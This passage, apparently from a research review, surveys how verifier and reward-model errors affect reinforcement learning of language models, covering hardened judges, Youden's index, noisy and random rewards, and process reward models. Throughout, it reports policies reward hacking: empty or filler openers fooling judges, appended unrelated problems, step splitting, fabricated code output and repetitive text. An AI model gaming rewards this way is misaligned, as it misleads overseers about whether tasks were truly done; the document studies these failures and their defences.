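A more thorough option is to train the judge to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on these and 160,000 ordinary labelled answers. It accepted the ten empty answers, none of which were in its training data, only 0.1% of the time, and it agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of this resistance probably came from the ordinary labelled answers,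 because Multi-sub RM, trained from the same base model on those 160,000 answers alone, accepted the empty answers only 1.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not use the new judge to train a policy.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) hardened a Qwen3-30B judge by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half a mixture of realistic wrong answers and strings known to fool judges. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the hardened one. Five of the ten runs on MATH and three on GSM8K collapsed into false positives with the original judge, and none did with the hardened judge. The average number of false positives in a MATH run fell from 655 to 42, out of 8,000 answers.

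These runs had no planted flaws. Most of the original judge's false positives were empty answers, which a weak policy can easily produce by accident. Hardening the judge almost eliminated them.

The evidence is still narrow. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, Li and colleagues recorded between 96 and 191 false positives per run, so this stronger policy still exploited the judge, though less. They reported no run pairing this policy with the hardened judge. Gupta and Joshi note that strings from a new search still fooled hardened judges about 9% to 31% of the time. Training a verifier on labelled answers is not enough by itself either. When Li and colleagues used General-Verifier as the reward, all five runs collapsed because it generated final answers for solutions that had been cut off before reaching one, then marked them correct.

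Discriminative verifiers have the best record so far against reward hacking. Huang and colleagues saw no hacking in their run with xVerify, and Lyu and colleagues saw none in their six runs with its smaller version, even with fake answers planted in the policy. But these policies had at most 7 billion parameters. The gain over a good rule checker may also be small. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify was far more accurate than the Hugging Face checker on fixed data, but training with it produced a policy that was only 0.8 points better. They also found only seven studies that had tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

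## Training on noisy and random rewards

The small gain from training with xVerify suggests that training can tolerate a good deal of verifier error. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers the verifier misjudges. Some models improve on mathematics tests after training with random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

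### The index J

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and a correct answer earns it with probability 1 − FNR (where FNR is the false-negative rate). The difference is

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

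GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any amount that correct and wrong answers receive equally. Only the difference $J$ remains, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average learning signal is exactly $J$ times what a perfect verifier would give. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, included the division. In a large group, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

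$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the error rates that Gupta and Joshi give for MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss depend on difficulty as well. The table applies the formula to both verifiers, assuming their errors are random and equally common at every difficulty.

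| Share of answers that are correct | Signal left with rule checker (%) | Signal left with LLM verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 31 |
| 50% | 90 | 51 |
| 90% | 68 | 37 |

False negatives do the most harm on easy problems, where there are many correct answers to reject, and false positives on hard problems, which are also where a policy has the most to learn.

A designer who knows the error rates can correct for them on average by replacing each reward $r$ with $(r - \text{FPR})/J$, which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, so both Cai and colleagues and *Noise-corrected GRPO* apply their corrections after normalising.

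### Rate and fate

Rad and colleagues went on to model how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes during training. In the simplest version, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Apart from $J$ and the leading minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so if $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, however noisy the verifier. In the paper's summary, noise changes the rate of learning but not its outcome. At $J$ = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If $J$ is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. The model applies only if there is no KL penalty and the policy sometimes answers correctly, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a balance between the reward and the reference model. That balance depends on $J$, so noise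 also lowers the final accuracy.

The model was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipping the results of the software tests. The table shows accuracy on new problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 12.8 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
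| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction every time. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up. At equal $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives, as the advantage formula implies for a policy that solves about 13% of problems. In large groups, the signal with false negatives alone would be more than twice as strong as with false positives alone. In groups of eight, it would be only about a quarter stronger, because most groups with false negatives alone would contain no reward.

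The best-known evidence that training can tolerate noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the rewards for randomly chosen questions. When they inverted rewards for 40% of questions, $J$ was only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the policy failed to learn.

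That result probably overstates how much the noisy reward taught the policy. The starting score was 5%, but the same untrained model averaged 41% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Much of the rise therefore probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected way. Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted only occurrences of 40 phrases, such as "we know that" and "let me check". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the policy reasoned past its length limit. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning learned in pretraining.

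There are several exceptions to the rule that random errors only slow learning:

- Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500 with 30% of questions inverted, where $J$ is still 0.4.
- Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which inverting whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time cost less than 2 points, while flipping just 10% of individual answers cost 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues had expected flips of individual answers to matter less.
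- In the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That setup had a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points.
- *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested directly whether more compute closes the gap, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The gap persisted even with many more answers per prompt.

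The "rate, not fate" claim describes the direction of learning fairly well, but a run with noisy rewards may not reach the same final performance as one with clean rewards.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Reassuringly, the policy cannot make random errors more likely by changing its answers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it can. The experiments used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the correct answer, and deliberately added faults to the checker. The table shows accuracy on new sums after up to 500 steps.

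| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
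| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm here, because the policy learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. Even the checker that rejected English only delayed learning. Qwen avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that the language detector misclassified.

Systematic false positives were much worse, and the "python" run is hard to reconcile with the $J$ analysis. That checker never rejected a correct answer, so $J$ equals one minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. $J$ was also close to 1 at the start, when few answers contained the word. Accuracy still collapsed because the policy could move towards the wrong answers that the checker rewarded, which $J$ does not distinguish from other wrong answers.

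The word itself does no harm, but the policy also learned the style of answering that goes with it. In the "python" run, it wrote code that was never run and then made up the output. In the "Certainly" run, it opened with the word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy stalled in that run because nearly every answer earned full reward, which left little signal for further improvement.

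To quantify this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing it would receive from a perfect checker. A positive value means that these answers are better than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
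|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

A frequent phrase associated with bad answers causes collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the policy repeated its instructions. A phrase associated with good answers spreads along with them even if it is rarer, and accuracy then stalls. A rarer phrase associated with bad answers tends to disappear before the policy exploits it. These findings complement the exposure score of Lyu and colleagues, which predicts which flaw a policy will find but not how much accuracy the policy will lose.

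It also explains why a checker's initial error rate poorly predicts how much its errors will harm training. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python", so the same fault had no effect. When the researchers accepted near misses in only one direction, halving the accepted range, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

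Using a perfect checker on one step in ten turned most stalls into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and the policy usually kept producing the triggers alongside correct reasoning.

The training log does not reveal the problem either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the record of prompts, answers and rewards would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, because the training loop never uses their true correctness. Detecting the problem or measuring $J$ requires some correctness labels from outside the loop. In their language-model experiment, such labels for a portion of the answers were enough to reverse a fall in accuracy.

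These experiments used small models doing arithmetic with planted faults, but the pattern held across three random seeds and in OLMo3-32B. Policies trained against real judges have collapsed in the same way, as in the case of the empty openers.

### Errors that match the policy's own mistakes

A third type of error comes from wrong reference answers. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can influence training only if the policy produces answers that match it. Suppose three of eight answers are correct, two share a common mistake, and three are wrong in other ways. If the reference is an arbitrary wrong number, no answer matches it and the group produces no update. If the reference contains the common mistake, the two answers with that mistake each get an advantage of 1.62, and the other six, including all the correct ones, each get −0.54.

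A wrong reference answer creates a systematic error, because it pushes the policy towards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. The policy can't learn to exploit such errors in general, since nothing in a question shows that its reference is wrong. The damage should therefore grow with the number of bad labels, but not uncontrollably.

Zhu and Kang found roughly this in a study that the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) presents on its website. They replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. Correcting the reward for noise did not help, even with the true error rates. Earlier work had reported smaller losses from "100% incorrect" labels, but many of those labels were correct. Zhu and Kang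 checked labels of this kind and found that 16.4% were correct.

Weak software tests cause a similar error, because they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the falsely accepted programs had real bugs. Yet the two policies differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, and their share did not grow during training. A larger model or a longer run might exploit the weak tests more.

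### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported an exception to the prediction that training achieves nothing when $J$ is zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards that carry little or no information about correctness.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
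| Agreement with the policy's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format | 13.8 |

The figure for incorrect labels is probably too high, given Zhu and Kang's findings on them. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. There are three competing explanations.

A random reward gives every answer an expected advantage of zero, so its updates should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's clipping rule prevents this. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the rule's 20% limit at 0.12. A token at 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise, though it does limit its fall. Over many random rewards, this asymmetry favours what the policy already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of program code, and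 Shao and colleagues argue that this tendency helps it. Llama and OLMo2 would then gain nothing because they have no equally useful tendency to amplify.

The best evidence that the model already had the ability comes from changing its prompt without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the random reward did. This also weakens the headline result, because it means the starting score was unusually low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* first among the papers whose starting scores they compared with official or standardised evaluations.

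The decisive test of this explanation is to repeat the random-reward run with clipping inactive, for example by making only one update per batch, while keeping everything else the same. If the gain persists across many seeds, clipping isn't the cause.

**Contaminated benchmarks.** A benchmark is contaminated if its problems were in the model's pretraining data, so the model may recall answers instead of working them out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, correct rewards gave a stable gain, but random and inverted rewards did not. Contamination explains the difference between model families and the results on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's release.

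It is strong evidence that the model had seen the test, but it doesn't explain how a random reward could favour memorised answers over others. Clipping could cause this, so the two explanations may both be right. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in Qwen2.5 that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper set out to show. A better test would use new problems that match MATH-500 in subject and difficulty. AIME 2025 is new but much harder, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might fail there for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

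**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Chen's team found that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. Clipping makes the policy more confident, but confidence alone was not enough to improve it. Chen's team proposes that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because fewer of the rewarded answers are wrong.

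The strongest evidence that model strength explains the gains is that other families also improve, which neither Qwen's coding habit nor its pretraining data can explain. But a random reward penalises correct answers as often as it rewards them, so strength better explains why a model might withstand such training than why it would improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that its training problems were uncontaminated, based on the published list of Qwen's data sources, but the memorisation evidence concerns test problems. A test of strength alone would compare models from several families that start with equal accuracy on new problems, each using its best prompt. If strength explains the gains, the models should improve about equally.

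No one has yet run these tests together, and the existing studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Contamination currently has the most direct evidence as an explanation of the MATH-500 figure, though the poor default prompt probably contributed somewhat. Contamination would not explain gains on clean problems, if those gains hold up.

The dispute also affects the evidence on noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Lv and colleagues found that a Qwen model tolerated noise on MATH-500, but this tolerance disappeared with Llama. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that every such study include a run with random rewards, a second model family, and problems newer than the model.

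## Scoring each step of the reasoning

An outcome reward credits every step of an answer equally, so it can reinforce bad reasoning and discourage good reasoning. A policy that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and earns full reward. If a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, the update discourages all ten.

A reward for matching answers may even favor bad reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) argues that a policy that cannot derive an answer does better by guessing one and checking whether it fits than by giving up, and that a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not test it in training.

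A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, so in principle it can reward nine sound steps and penalise a flawed tenth. But a PRM is itself a learned model, and policies have repeatedly learned to exploit its errors. How much this matters depends partly on how the trainer turns step scores into advantages.

### Where the step labels come from

The best-known training set for PRMs is PRM800K, which comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Human annotators judged whether each step in model-written solutions was correct. This was slow work, requiring 800,000 labels for only 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong.

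*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A model writes several continuations from each step, and the step's label depends on how many of them reach the known correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, for example, the step could score 0.75. This requires a lot of compute, and it measures how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. The two can differ because a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a sound one if the rest of the problem is hard.

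ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, suggests that the difference matters. A PRM trained with *Math-Shepherd* labels scores 31.5 out of 100 on it, and one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. (The two started from different base models, so the labels explain only part of the gap.)

Newer methods need neither annotators nor known answers. Rahman and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. These labels agreed with the team's annotations on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Showing the checker the correct answer produced a slightly worse PRM (66.4 on ProcessBench, against 67.5). When it saw the answer, the checker tended to approve flawed steps if the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps if the final answer was wrong, the same weakness that step labels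 are supposed to remove.

### Good at ranking, disappointing in training

PRMs first proved useful for choosing among finished answers. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K and used it to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem. The chosen answers were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote over the same 1,024 answers.

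Training a policy on step scores has worked less well. DeepSeek-R1's developers, who rewarded final answers instead, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a PRM's score as the reward for the whole answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

Practitioners who use a PRM to rank answers usually judge each answer by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the standard method for training a policy with a PRM adds up the step scores instead. They proposed a method called PURE, which uses the lowest score in training as well.

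### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Deciding how much each step contributed to the result is called credit assignment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step, called its return, is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. For a solution with step scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the sum-form return of step $t$ is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$$

(The general formula also discounts later rewards, but PURE's analysis leaves that out.) The min-form return depends on the worst step, $w$:

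$$G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. Steps after it get no credit or blame.

Take a solution that plans its approach in two steps, makes an error in the third and finishes with a harmless fourth:

| Step | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
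| 1. Restate the problem | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2. Outline a method | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 3. Calculate, with an error | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| 4. State the result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Although the solution fails, its two opening steps have positive returns under the sum form, so training reinforces them and discourages the calculation. (This example ignores the baseline, which also affects the actual advantages.) Over many problems, the policy learns to plan and not to calculate. Cheng and colleagues show this in a real nine-step solution from training. The sum form raised the probability of the three planning steps and lowered that of the faulty solution steps, while the min form lowered the probability of every step.

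The sum form also favours longer solutions. Ten steps that score 0.2 each add up to 2.0, while two steps that score 0.9 each add up to 1.8. Under the min form, the shorter solution scores higher, 0.9 to 0.2, because a solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring step and adding steps can't raise it.

Both forms still give the policy an incentive to stop early. If the policy in the example had stopped after outlining its method, the first step's return would have risen from 1.0 to 1.5 under the sum form and from −0.6 to 0.7 under the min form. A policy can therefore avoid a low minimum by leaving out any step that could be wrong.

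PURE needs only one change to existing training code. It multiplies each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}} \, r_i$$

The team set $T$ to 0.1. With this setting, the erroneous step in the example gets 99.9% of the weight, so the ordinary sum of the weighted scores is almost exactly the min-form return.

### What PURE achieved

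The experiments used three Qwen2.5 policies and about 8,000 problems from MATH. One set of runs used only an answer check as the reward, another used only the PRM, and a third used the PRM on every problem and also checked answers on a random tenth.

With the sum form, training the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model's 39.5%. Adding the answer checks did not prevent the collapse. With the min form, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the runs with a PRM matched the MATH-500 accuracy of answer checking in about 30% of the training steps. (Each of those steps takes more compute, because a 7-billion-parameter PRM has to read every solution.)

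| Average over five benchmarks (%) | Untrained | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM plus 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM-only runs did about as well as the runs trained with answer checking, without using any reference answers in training, which is impressive. The paper's headline figure of 53.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. Of its 5.0-point lead over answer checking alone, 4.5 points come from one small competition set, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods' averages differ by only about half a point. The smaller lead on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks. All the scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

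### Three ways to hack a step reward

Each of the hacks that Cheng and colleagues observed had a different cause.

In the first, the policy planned without solving, which the sum form encourages. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it listed seven steps, such as simplifying the expression and combining the results, but never calculated anything.

In the second case, the policy wrote the whole solution as one step by leaving out the blank lines at which the PRM split solutions. This happened because the baseline subtracted the average step reward of the other answers at every step. If that average is 0.1, an answer with a total reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.5 when written as one step, but 0 when written as six. The team fixed this by computing the baseline per token.

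In the third, the policy wrote no solution and answered only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. The min form does not prevent this, because an answer without mathematics has no bad step. Every PRM-only run eventually showed reward hacking, which began at about step 270 in the run on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it, presumably because an empty answer then sometimes received no reward.

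In a run that doubled the weight of the process rewards, the policy began to write very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Treating repetitive answers as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words. The PRM didn't catch the repetition either, because its training data contained no similar examples.

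Changing how a PRM is trained can delay hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels, using a language model's probabilities to estimate where the first error was. As a reward, this PRM was hacked less often and less severely than one trained on the human labels, but it was still hacked. More accurate labels do not guarantee a safer reward. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a fixed PRM becomes less accurate as training proceeds.

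### Longer solutions, shorter solutions and extra problems

Rahman and colleagues found that small changes to the reward formula can produce opposite hacks. Their PRM writes out a judgement of every step and then a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the two:

$$R = 0.4 \, \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \, y$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps judged correct, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $y$ is the verdict (1 or 0). The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270, and the longer version used nine steps for a conversion that had taken two. Both versions reached the same correct answer.

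With one bad step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of good steps from 0.947 to 0.974, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But if every answer in a GRPO group gets the same verdict, their rewards differ only in this share, and dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-sized advantages. This may be why such a small bonus had a large effect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also describes wordy but empty steps as a typical way to exploit step-level rewards.

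Another formula divided each step's score by the number of steps. The policy then put its entire solution into a single step, because a lone step keeps its full score while each of $n$ steps keeps only $1/n$ of it. A third design gave a step positive credit only if it was correct and the solution succeeded, and negative credit only if it was wrong and the solution failed. This gave the best average accuracy on three benchmarks (44.0%, against 41.1% with the verdict alone). Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions kept getting longer. The PRM had trouble finding errors in very long solutions, so few steps lost their credit.

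The most damaging hack exploited the verdict rather than the step scores. When the reward had no formatting rules, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a problem about a woman's walking time, where the correct answer was 204 minutes. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the reward model gave it full marks. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero. The team prevented this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

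With those rules in place, a policy trained with the same reward model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for answer checking. The policy was rewarded only on the reward model's final verdict, so this result doesn't show that step-level rewards help, though results like it are often cited in their favour. The step-by-step checks may have helped the reward model reach a better verdict.

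### Rewards that depend on wording

A step reward can also rise because the reasoning sounds better. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only a PRM's score as the reward. With one PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To see what the policy had learned, the researchers had a language model rephrase the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. If the reward had risen because the reasoning had improved, rephrasing should not have affected the reward.

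| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained, but this does not show that the reasoning improved by that much, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. The PRM may also have rewarded content that looked relevant but did not help solve the problem.

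With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which marks the first wrong step, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's whole answer was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward for a solution was its lowest step score, as in PURE, so a single harmless sentence was the safest answer. LLM judges of final answers also wrongly accepted almost the same opener.

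This was a hard test for any PRM. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost no AIME problems, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, and gaming the reward was the only way to raise it much. The PURE policies, which trained on easier problems, improved for many steps before reward hacking began.

### Mixing step scores with the outcome

*VeriGate* (2026) describes the central problem as adding step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of an outcome reward. A simple approach is to give the step scores a fixed weight. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tried this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* on a much longer task, film trailer editing, where an agent views footage, runs tools and finally delivers a result.

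They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks for 50 updates. One language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn of the agent's work, while the outcome reward came from automatic checks and a different model. The advantage for each turn was

$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A^{\text{process}}$$

where the process part compares a turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task. The researchers compared no process reward, a fixed weight ($\lambda$ = 0.5), and a weight that stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero over the next ten.

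| Training reward | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off before finishing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1 |
| Decaying process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The judge gave high scores to turns in which the agent inspected footage and reasoned carefully, so the agent did more and more of both until it ran out of its budget. Each turn may have been reasonable on its own, but careful inspection is useless if the agent never delivers an edit.

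Fine Cut, in which the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit, was an exception, because even the fixed weight beat the outcome reward there. Its tasks were by far the longest, averaging over 60 turns after outcome-only training, compared with 30 to 40 for the others. The untrained model's attempts also mixed good and bad turns much more evenly. The researchers measured this as $2\min(n_+, n_-)/(n_+ + n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad turns. It is 0 if all the rated turns are of one kind and 1 for an even split. Fine Cut scored 0.65, and the other three task types scored between 0.30 and 0.39. Giving every turn the same credit is roughly right when an attempt is mostly good or mostly bad, but it is wrong for about half of the rated turns when the attempt is evenly mixed.

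The decay schedule kept most of the benefit. The policy learned useful habits from the step scores early on, and later updates optimised only the result. But Zhao, Cao and Hu chose the timing after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, so the same schedule may not suit other tasks. On the three shorter task types, the schedule barely improved on the outcome reward alone (averaging 0.568 against 0.559).

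### When step scores help

The risk is much lower when a program can check the steps against a known solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, whose reference solutions spell out every calculation. Their process reward was the share of the policy's steps that matched the reference calculations, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

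| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |

Rewarding only the steps beat rewarding only the answer by about 10 points. This makes sense for a very small model, which often gets the answer wrong but can still earn partial credit for correct calculations. The last reference calculation also usually gives the answer, so the process reward was not really separate from the outcome. Each figure comes from a single run, so the dip at a weight of 0.1 may be chance, though the team suspects that the two rewards conflicted.

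Higher accuracy did not come with better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning from the process-only policy was logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only policy and 56% for the untrained model. The process-only policy wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. Adding a 10% weight on the answer raised its share of well-formed reasoning to 60% and lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. The sample is small, but the result suggests that rewarding correct steps does not necessarily produce a coherent argument.

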